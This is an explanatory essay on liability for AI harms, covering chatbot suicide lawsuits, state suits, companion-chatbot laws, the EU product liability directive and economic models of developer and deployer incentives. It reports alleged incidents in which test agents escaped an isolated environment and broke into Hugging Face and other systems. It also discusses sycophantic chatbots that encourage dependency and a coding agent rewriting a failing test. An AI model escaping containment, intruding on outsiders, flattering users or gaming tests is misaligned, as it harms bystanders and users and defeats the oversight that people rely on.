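Under this distinction, weak age checks and characters that claim to be human are plausible design defects. Sycophancy is harder to classify because users encounter it as sentences, but it results from how the developer trained the model. If courts looked only at the sentences, developers could train models to flatter people without facing product liability. An injured user could point to a less sycophantic model as the safer alternative design if courts looked at the training.

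The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. None of these rulings established the facts, because at this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the decision would attract more lawsuits and warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

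The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury. The court dismissed the suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Defendants pay under a confidential settlement, but other developers can't learn from it how much a similar failure would cost them. Character.AI, which went into bankruptcy in October 2026, also avoided any finding on whether its app was defective.

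### Raine and the San Francisco cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT caused his suicide and bring claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

OpenAI denies causing the death. In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, it wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also blames his misuse of the service (Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025)). The referrals suggest that the safeguards worked to some extent, but the family could argue that a system that had recognised the danger so many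 times should have done more than repeat the advice. The misuse defence is also limited because manufacturers are expected to design for misuse they can foresee.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers these seven suits and *Raine*. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four of the eight claim negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness.

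In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT, so that one court would handle their shared legal questions. Microsoft is also a defendant. By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed a team of lawyers to lead them (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). The open questions include whether ChatGPT is a product, and whether Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers text that a chatbot writes.

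One of the newest cases concerns the death of Mathias Habib, whom the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe in a press release as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the court accepts this account, OpenAI can't attribute his death to an earlier illness, as it did in part of its *Raine* defence, but his family will still have to show that the conversations caused the death. Two adults who sued at the same time allege that ChatGPT caused psychosis from which they are recovering.

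Whether OpenAI is legally responsible to the San Francisco families was still undecided when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026. Courts elsewhere have ruled on narrower points. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg while a related state case went ahead (Daily Journal (2026)). Juries have not yet ruled on this kind of liability for chatbots, but they have accepted a similar theory for social media. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes two verdicts in March, in New Mexico and California, that held platforms liable for harm to minors.

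Access to chat logs could affect a developer's incentives as much as the legal rules do. In another April case, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers an alleged stalker's logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Suppose a flaw contributes to 50 deaths, with damages of $10 million each. If families can trace and prove only a tenth of these cases, the developer expects to pay $50 million. In the first section's example, it would then spend $3.5 million on safety and accept a 10% yearly chance of the failure. If access to logs let families prove 40% of the cases, the developer would expect to pay $200 million, so it would spend $10.4 million on safety and reduce the yearly chance to 2.5%.

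### Attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June, in what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first suit by a state against the company.

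The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They say the products encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They describe sycophancy as a way of making users dependent. They also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data and to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

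The complaints also cover misaligned behaviour by agents. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. California filed its own suit over the Hugging Face attack in November.

An attorney general who sues over false advertising usually doesn't have to prove that the product injured a particular person, which avoids the causation problem in the example of the 150 patients. The penalties can also be large. Arizona's consumer fraud law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so if a court treated each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. Judges decide how to count violations and can award much less than the maximum.

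Rules against false safety claims have a drawback, because a developer can comply by making fewer claims. A documentation warranty gives it the same reason to say less. State laws against unfair practices may cover a developer's conduct as well as its advertising, and a court can order changes to the product. That could protect people who would never have sued, including those who liked the product's sycophantic answers.

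### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and it must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them.

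Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum helps people whose losses are hard to value, but they still have to show that the violation caused an injury.

SB 243's rules for minors apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives a company some reason not to find out. SB 243 also does little to restrict sycophancy outside conversations about self-harm, so a chatbot could congratulate someone on stopping their blood-pressure tablets without violating the law. The law exempts bots that only provide customer service or help with business tasks, so it applies almost entirely to the consumer market.

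New York has a similar law, in force since November 2025, but only its attorney general can enforce it. California's AB 316 bars a company that developed or used an AI from defending itself against an injured person's claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The company can still dispute causation.

### The EU's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems by name. This contradicts Hyperdimensional's statement that Europe's liability rules for software don't apply to AI. The EU did drop the AI Liability Directive, but that was a separate proposal. An existing chatbot could come under the new rules when its developer substantially modifies it.

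An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and causation, but not carelessness. Only human beings can claim, although an insurer that has compensated an injured person may take over the claim.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A family's photos, deleted by an agent | Yes, if restoring them costs money |
| A laptop used for both home and work | Yes |
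| A company's customer records, deleted by an agent | No |
| A company's lost profits | No |

The directive excludes business losses because its purpose is to protect individuals, while businesses can allocate financial risk through contracts and insurance. An agent's deletion of data could therefore entitle a family to compensation, while a company that suffered the same loss would get only what its contract provides. Individuals can claim lost earnings if a chatbot's bad advice leaves them unable to work, but they can't claim purely financial losses, such as money lost on a bad investment tip.

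Under the directive, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the case plausible. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product is defective. The court can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes them excessively hard to prove, if the claimant shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions with its own evidence. A developer that never tested for sycophancy would have little such evidence, so the directive partly corrects the incentive not to test.

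Contract terms, including disclaimers and caps, can't exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. A developer could still argue that bad advice isn't a product defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from product liability. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its main function is to produce answers, but courts will have to decide whether that makes a dangerous answer a defect in the software.

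### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed

Both companies introduced new safeguards soon after lawsuits or official inquiries.

| Date | Change | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds suicide-prevention pop-ups and a reminder after an hour of use | *Garcia* filed that month |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | Two Texas families sue that month |
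| March 2025 | Character.AI offers parents weekly activity reports | Planned since December |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, including quiet hours and alerts about possible self-harm | *Raine* filed in August; Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry opens on 11 September |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI completes a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, after first limiting them to two hours a day | FTC inquiry; SB 243 signed in October |
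| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI begins using age prediction to apply teenage settings | Seven suits filed in November; SB 243 in force since 1 January |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced the companies' safeguards. Bloomberg Law reports that OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve on the day the Raines sued, and it announced the parental controls a week later. But companies can't design and test a new safeguard in a day, so they had probably started some of this work earlier, and the lawsuits may have affected when they announced it.

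The cause of Character.AI's ban is harder to identify. The company announced it on 29 October 2025, a year after *Garcia* and a day after two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In explaining the decision, Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025, after a Reuters investigation and a senator's inquiry, which suggests that publicity and political pressure can produce changes without an injury suit.

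Lawsuits may have contributed to that pressure, since *Garcia* and *Raine* gave reporters and legislators detailed accounts of what the chatbots had allegedly written. A good test of their effect would compare developers that were sued with similar ones that weren't, using the same measurements before and after the suits. But there are few large developers, and many events happened in the same months, so the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the suits probably sped up some of the changes.

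Parental controls and age prediction work only inside the consumer app, but retraining the model can help everyone who uses it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable answers in several kinds of mental health conversation by 65% to 80%.

### Whether the lawsuits are worth their cost

Polinsky and Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that lawsuits over widely sold products often cost more than they are worth. They say that government regulation and the fear of losing customers already make such products safer, and that insurance already compensates many victims. They cite studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines that found little sign that liability improved safety. On average, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

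John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied to Polinsky and Shavell in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), arguing that buyers often can't see a product's dangers, that regulators miss some of them, and that many victims are poorly insured. They also valued the chance for an injured person to hold a company to account, which a comparison of costs leaves out. Polinsky and Shavell answered that their critics had no statistical evidence that product liability makes products safer.

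Ganuza, Gomez and Robles made a different objection in *Product Liability versus Reputation* (2016). In their model, legal liability makes reputation work better, because customers don't have to punish a company as harshly to keep it careful. Liability and reputation are therefore partly complements, and a strong reputation isn't a good reason to abolish liability.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies poorly to chatbots, even though they are among the most widely used products in the world. No American regulator approves chatbots before their release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with vaccines. Sycophantic answers can lead to the rare, slow and hard-to-trace harms that Polinsky and Shavell expect customers to punish only weakly. The lack of evidence that liability improved aircraft safety is also of little relevance to chatbots, because their makers face far less regulation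 than aircraft makers do.

Suppose chatbot suits pay victims $100 million a year and incur another $100 million in legal costs. The payments move money from companies to families, so the cost to society is the second $100 million. If each life is valued at $13 million, the suits would have to prevent about eight deaths a year to cover that cost, plus enough further harm to justify the cost of any extra safety work. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among that many people at risk, even slightly better responses could prevent eight deaths, but badly designed responses could cause as many if fear of lawsuits led developers to end conversations that were helping.

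Polinsky and Shavell also worry that liability raises prices and discourages people from buying useful products. Free users pay nothing, so a developer is more likely to respond to liability by restricting access. Character.AI's ban protects teenagers who would have been harmed, but it also takes the app away from those who enjoyed it safely.

Hyperdimensional proposes using contracts instead. AI systems would negotiate terms for each commercial use, and developers would in return be protected from tort claims. Compensation would be more predictable than in court, where a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums. This could work for a business that knows what its agent will do and what a mistake would cost, but it would work badly for a 15-year-old who first asks for homework help, because neither side would know at that point which risks to negotiate.

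## Companies that put another firm's model in front of their own customers

People harmed by a deployer's chatbot or hiring software usually claim against the deployer, because that is the company they dealt with. The developer's incentive to fix the model then depends on how much of the loss the deployer can recover from the developer, and on whether deployers respond by choosing safer models.

### Following a claim up the chain

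Suppose an airline pays a developer $1.2 million a year for a model and builds a chatbot on it. The chatbot wrongly tells 20,000 passengers that they can claim a discount after flying, and each of them loses $650. The airline pays them $13 million and asks the developer to cover it.

The developer's intellectual-property indemnity doesn't cover this. The airline would have to show that the developer broke the contract or was negligent, which could be hard because Anthropic, for example, leaves customers to decide where a person should review outputs. The developer could also argue that compensation paid to passengers is an excluded indirect loss. Even if the airline won, the twelve-month cap would limit its recovery to $1.2 million, about 9% of what it had paid out.

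The passengers could sue OpenAI, the model's developer, instead. They never agreed to the $1.2 million cap on OpenAI's liability in its contract with the airline, but courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. If the passengers won, OpenAI could ask the airline to reimburse the whole $13 million, because the contract doesn't cap the airline's indemnity.

A court might refuse to make the airline pay for OpenAI's own negligence unless the contract clearly required it. Anthropic's terms are milder because the customer doesn't have to cover a claim to the extent it arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of the law.

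### Who paid in three cases

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that gave the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount, but the airline refused a refund.

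In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

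No chatbot supplier was a party to the case, and Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably an older kind. The ruling is therefore better evidence of what deployers owe their customers than of what developers owe deployers. It also leaves room for a contractual defence, because Air Canada relied on terms that it never showed the tribunal. The sum involved was only C$812, and few companies would start an arbitration against a supplier to recover so little.

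The consulting firm Deloitte also bore the cost of errors in work it had done with AI. In October 2025 it agreed to refund the final instalment of its contract of about A$440,000 with the Australian government. Its report on a welfare compliance system had cited academic papers that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the errors after publication. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud.

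The refund embarrassed Deloitte and cost it money, but the firm would have had a weak claim against its suppliers. A consultant can check references before delivering a report, and the client was paying for that kind of care. If Microsoft's terms were similar to OpenAI's, Deloitte would have been responsible for checking the model's output.

Derek Mobley directly sued Workday, the supplier of software that employers use to screen job applicants. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that he first sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) adds his allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him.

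In July 2024 a federal judge in California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court again refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026. The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026).

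Workday has argued that California's civil rights laws don't apply to the case. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it would seem to expose a California company to the laws of every state and of other countries. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

If the agency theory succeeds, an applicant can hold the supplier liable without relying on its contracts with employers. Suing the supplier also makes patterns easier to see, because 100 rejections through the same software might reveal a common cause that one employer's rejection of one applicant would not. But the theory is weaker against a developer that only provides a general-purpose model. If an employer used OpenAI's API to build its own screening tool, OpenAI could say that it had never taken on the job of choosing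 applicants.

### Dividing the preventive work

Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. A model developer couldn't have made that correction, because it wouldn't know the airline's refund policy. But a developer can train a model to admit when it doesn't know a policy, which benefits every company that deploys it.

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, by the researcher Benjamin Laufer, describes a similar division for software that summarises doctors' notes. The model's developer makes choices about training, general evaluation, safeguards and documentation. The software company handles clinical validation, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), human review and error monitoring. The developer can't anticipate every clinical use, and the software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited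 from the model.

| Failure | What the developer can do | What the deployer can do | Who can prevent it more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot misstates a refund policy | Train the model to admit uncertainty | Supply the current policy and send difficult questions to staff | Usually the deployer |
| A coding agent rewrites a failing test | Train the model not to cheat | Make the test files read-only | The deployer, unless the agent has good reasons to edit tests |
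| A health chatbot praises a dangerous decision | Train the model to disagree with users | Add instructions and monitor conversations | Usually the developer |
| A hiring tool rejects older applicants | Test the model for bias | Compare rejection rates by age | Each can catch causes that the other would miss |

The permissions a deployer sets for a model are most reliable when ordinary software enforces them. If an airline's payment system refuses any refund above $100, the limit holds even when the model ignores its instructions. An airline that only tells the model not to exceed $100 is relying on how well the developer trained it to follow instructions. Permissions can't stop a chatbot from giving bad advice, though, because giving advice requires only the ability to write.

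Human review works best when the deployer can identify the risky cases. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year, of which 20,000 concern refunds, and it gives the wrong answer in 1% of those. At $650 each, the 200 errors cost $130,000. If human review costs $3 per answer and catches 90% of errors, reviewing the refund answers costs $60,000 and prevents $117,000 in losses. Reviewing every conversation would cost $3 million. The developer can't target its efforts this way, because it doesn't know which mistakes would be expensive for each deployer.

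OpenAI assigns much of this work to health professionals in its service terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare. They must verify the product's answers and use their own judgment about patients rather than rely mainly on its output. They must not use it to analyse medical images or heart traces. Doctors can compare an answer with the patient's symptoms, so some of this responsibility belongs with them.

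### When a safety rule applies only to deployers

A rule that requires deployers to do more about safety can lead the developer to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this problem with a game, later published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A developer first chooses how safe and how capable to make a model. A deployer sees the result, decides how much to improve it and sells the product. They share the revenue, which rises with safety and capability, and each pays for its own improvements. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm.

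An earlier version by Laufer and colleagues includes a simpler game about safety alone. Each unit of safety adds 1 to revenue, and an improvement of x costs the firm that makes it x². If the two firms split the revenue equally, each gains 0.5 from another unit of safety. Each firm stops at x = 0.25, because the marginal cost, 2x, then equals that gain. The two improvements give the product a final safety of 0.5. The table compares this result with three possible rules.

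| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the firms would reach a safety level of 0.5. A minimum of 0.49 lowers safety because the developer knows that the deployer has to reach 0.49 to sell the product, so the developer leaves all the safety work to the deployer. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule would. At the lower end of that range, safety falls by almost a quarter.

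A minimum of 0.6 improves safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the deployer from leaving the deal. When the rules bind both firms, both earn more than they would without regulation. Each firm wants the other to invest more but can't trust the other's promise to do so, and the rules make both promises binding.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in the full game, a weak rule for deployers can backfire whenever both firms would have invested in safety and performance without it. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of an improvement. A rule that applies only to the developer doesn't backfire. The effect also appears in simulations where the firms bargain over how to share revenue.

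The game assumes that buyers reward safety, which they can do only if they notice it. It also measures safety on a single scale, so the deployer can make up for anything the developer doesn't do. Even if the deployer's work cost ten times as much, a minimum of 0.27 would lead the developer to cut its contribution from 0.25 to about 0.15. But if no amount of monitoring could make up for poor training, the developer couldn't cut back without losing the sale. The result is therefore more worrying for work that either firm could do, such as filtering harmful answers, than for removing a hidden tendency to deceive.

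Liability also differs from a minimum standard because a deployer that faces damages can choose to accept some risk. Laufer cautions in the *Fast Company* article that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

### Liability for the operator or the developer

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a University of Barcelona working paper by De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), compares two liability rules. In its model, a professional such as a doctor or an architect decides whether to take a risky step that could harm somebody else. An AI gives advice, which is correct when the AI is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The professional can spend resources to check the advice, and the developer can spend resources to make the AI more reliable. The professional knows how reliable the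 technology generally is but can't see how much reliability the developer has added.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, the risky step earns the professional 4 and has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If it goes wrong, it causes harm of 20 and costs the professional another 4 in reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The results below apply the paper's formulas at two starting levels of reliability. Total value is the professional's gain minus the harm and all other costs.

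| Starting reliability | Who pays for harm | Reliability after investment | Does the professional check? | Chance of harm | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Professional | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 90% | Professional | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | 98% | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

A professional who is liable for harm has the right incentive to check the AI's work, but the developer doesn't improve the AI because it can't charge for reliability that nobody sees. If the developer is liable instead, it improves the AI, but the professional stops checking. In one example, making the professional liable is better when the AI's starting reliability is below about 65%, and making the developer liable is better above that. At 50%, the checks are worth more than the improvement, while at 90% the professional wouldn't check under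 either rule, so making the developer liable improves the AI without losing any checks.

The professional stops checking partly because the loss of reputation is small. If it were larger, a professional might check too much when the developer was liable, or avoid a useful AI. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the professional has checked. This encourages checking, but some of the checking would only shift liability to the developer, and courts would need proof that the professional had checked. Better checking can also make the AI less reliable, because a developer that expects to pay for fewer errors has less reason to prevent them.

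The standard contracts resemble the rule that makes the professional pay. That rule could be sensible while an AI still makes frequent mistakes, because it gives deployers a reason to check. The case for it weakens as AI improves and people check less. The economic model doesn't show when this happens with real products, because that depends on the harm, the cost of checking and how many mistakes a person would catch. It also covers only a single purchase, so it leaves out a developer's fear of losing repeat customers.

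### Whether deployers' losses reach the developer through purchasing

Deployers' liability could give a developer a reason to make its model more reliable, even if the developer pays no claims. A deployer that has to compensate customers for a model's mistakes should be willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer. De Chiara and colleagues find that when the professional using an AI can see how reliable it is, the developer invests the efficient amount in reliability, even though the professional bears all the liability. The developer does so because it can charge for each improvement.

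Suppose 100 deployers use a model whose errors cost each deployer's customers a total of $2 million a year, and a rival model would halve the errors. If every harmed customer claimed successfully, each deployer would save $1 million a year by switching. The developer with the worse model would have to cut its prices by up to $100 million a year in total or lose business. With that much at stake, the developer in the first section's example would spend $6.9 million on safety and accept a 5% yearly chance of failure.

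But most people who lose a small sum won't bring a claim. If only one in ten did, the total saving from switching would be $10 million. If, in addition, only a fifth of the deployers could tell which model was safer, the saving would fall to $2 million. Both figures are below the $25 million at which the developer in the example starts spending on safety. The pressure on the developer can therefore disappear even if courts correctly decide every claim that reaches them.

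A deployer also has options other than changing models. It could correct the chatbot's instructions, send more questions to staff, add a warning or withdraw the chatbot. For a misstated refund policy, correcting the instructions would probably be cheaper and more effective than a new model. For deception or flattery, a warning could protect the deployer from claims without changing how the model behaves.

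None of the three cases shows a deployer's loss leading a developer to retrain a model. They are weak evidence that this never happens, because deployers rarely publish why they changed suppliers, and a developer might respond to complaints privately. A better test would be whether deployers that had paid claims later switched models more often than similar companies that hadn't.

Purchasing pressure is probably strongest when a software supplier buys from the developer and serves many deployers. A supplier that runs chatbots for 500 airlines, shops and banks can compare models on the same questions and notice patterns in errors that any one client would see as isolated mistakes. It can also move all 500 clients' business to another developer. But it will look for safer models only if its clients hold it responsible for the errors. Its contracts with them may contain the same liability caps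 and disclaimers as its contract with the developer.

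## Bystanders, insolvent defendants and insurance

When an AI agent attacks a company that isn't a customer of the developer or the deployer, the company's main leverage over the developer is a legal claim, which is worth little if the developer can't pay.

### Why customers don't pay to protect strangers

Suppose a developer offers a bank a version of its coding agent that is less likely to attack other companies' computers. This version would cost an extra $100,000 a year and prevent an average of $300,000 of harm to strangers. The bank will buy it only if it expects to bear at least a third of that harm through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. It might, because a victim could trace an attack to the bank's account and knows that a bank can pay. A student running the same agent has less to fear, since few victims would sue someone with no money. Businesses therefore probably do more than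 consumers to protect outsiders, but neither has a reason to pay to prevent all the harm they could.

The attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, involved no customer. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing experimental models, hundreds of agents escaped from a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

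OpenAI was running the test for its own purposes, so no sales contract covered the attack. Hugging Face had no warranty to rely on, but it also hadn't agreed to a liability cap. To hold OpenAI liable, it would probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless or broke a law against computer intrusion. Product liability might not help, because OpenAI hadn't sold the models to anyone. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists developers' internal use of their models among the activities that product liability doesn't fit well.

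### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, deliberately left out protections that it builds into its public models, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised these tests.

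OpenAI's agents affected other outsiders besides Hugging Face. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's complaint lists earlier incidents at the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, and alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. The state says some agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses, so the people harmed may include workers who have never used an OpenAI product.

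OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If other labs have the same problem, California will find it harder to show that OpenAI was unusually careless. But a whole industry can take too little care, especially when most of the victims are outsiders. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

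California wants fines of $2,500 per violation. The maximum total would be $200,000 if a judge counted each of 80 incidents once, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted a million Californians who had seen a misleading safety claim. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and a court order to change them. The order could matter more than the money because it could require better monitoring even where the developer wouldn't find it worthwhile. None of these remedies would directly compensate Hugging Face.

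### Companies that can't pay

A company with $50 million in assets loses all of it whether it causes $50 million of harm or $200 million, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm above $50 million. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Bankruptcy limits what the company pays, as a liability cap in a contract would, but the victims never agreed to the limit.

In the first section's example, a developer that counted the full $200 million of harm would spend $10.4 million a year on safety. If it had only $50 million in assets, the cost it counted, S, would fall to $50 million. It would then spend $3.5 million a year, and the yearly chance of failure would rise from 2.5% to 10%. If victims could also trace only half of such failures to the developer, it would spend nothing.

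*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes a partial offset identified by the economist Randolph Beard. If a company would lose everything after an accident, each dollar it had already spent on safety is one that would otherwise have gone to the victims, so safety effectively costs the company slightly less. For the company with $50 million, this raises the best level of safety spending only from about $3.5 million to $3.6 million. The effect is even smaller when accidents are rarer.

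Character.AI, which families had sued over the deaths of teenagers, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at over $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs court approval.

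In a bankruptcy sale, the buyer normally takes the business free of most old claims, and the people who are owed money share the proceeds. Bankruptcy costs and lenders with rights over the company's assets are usually paid first. If $20 million were left to meet $100 million of claims, an injured person would receive 20 cents for each dollar owed. Families might recover more from the company's liability insurance or from other defendants, such as Google in *Garcia*. Families generally need the bankruptcy court's permission to continue suing a bankrupt company.

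The sale could also affect the evidence. Character.AI says the service will keep running and user data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18. Excluding these protects children's privacy, but a teenager's conversations may be the best evidence of what caused an injury. Families who haven't yet sued would need someone to preserve those conversations.

Injury claims can take years, so a company that looks able to pay when it releases a product may have little left when a court rules. Founders who expect to sell the company or run out of money before then have less reason to worry about those claims.

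### Large developers

The biggest developers could pay for almost any accident that has happened so far. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a claim of that size themselves, because each has assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout's 2025 description of Anthropic as one of the smaller start-ups is out of date, because the company went public in November 2026 with a share offering of about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

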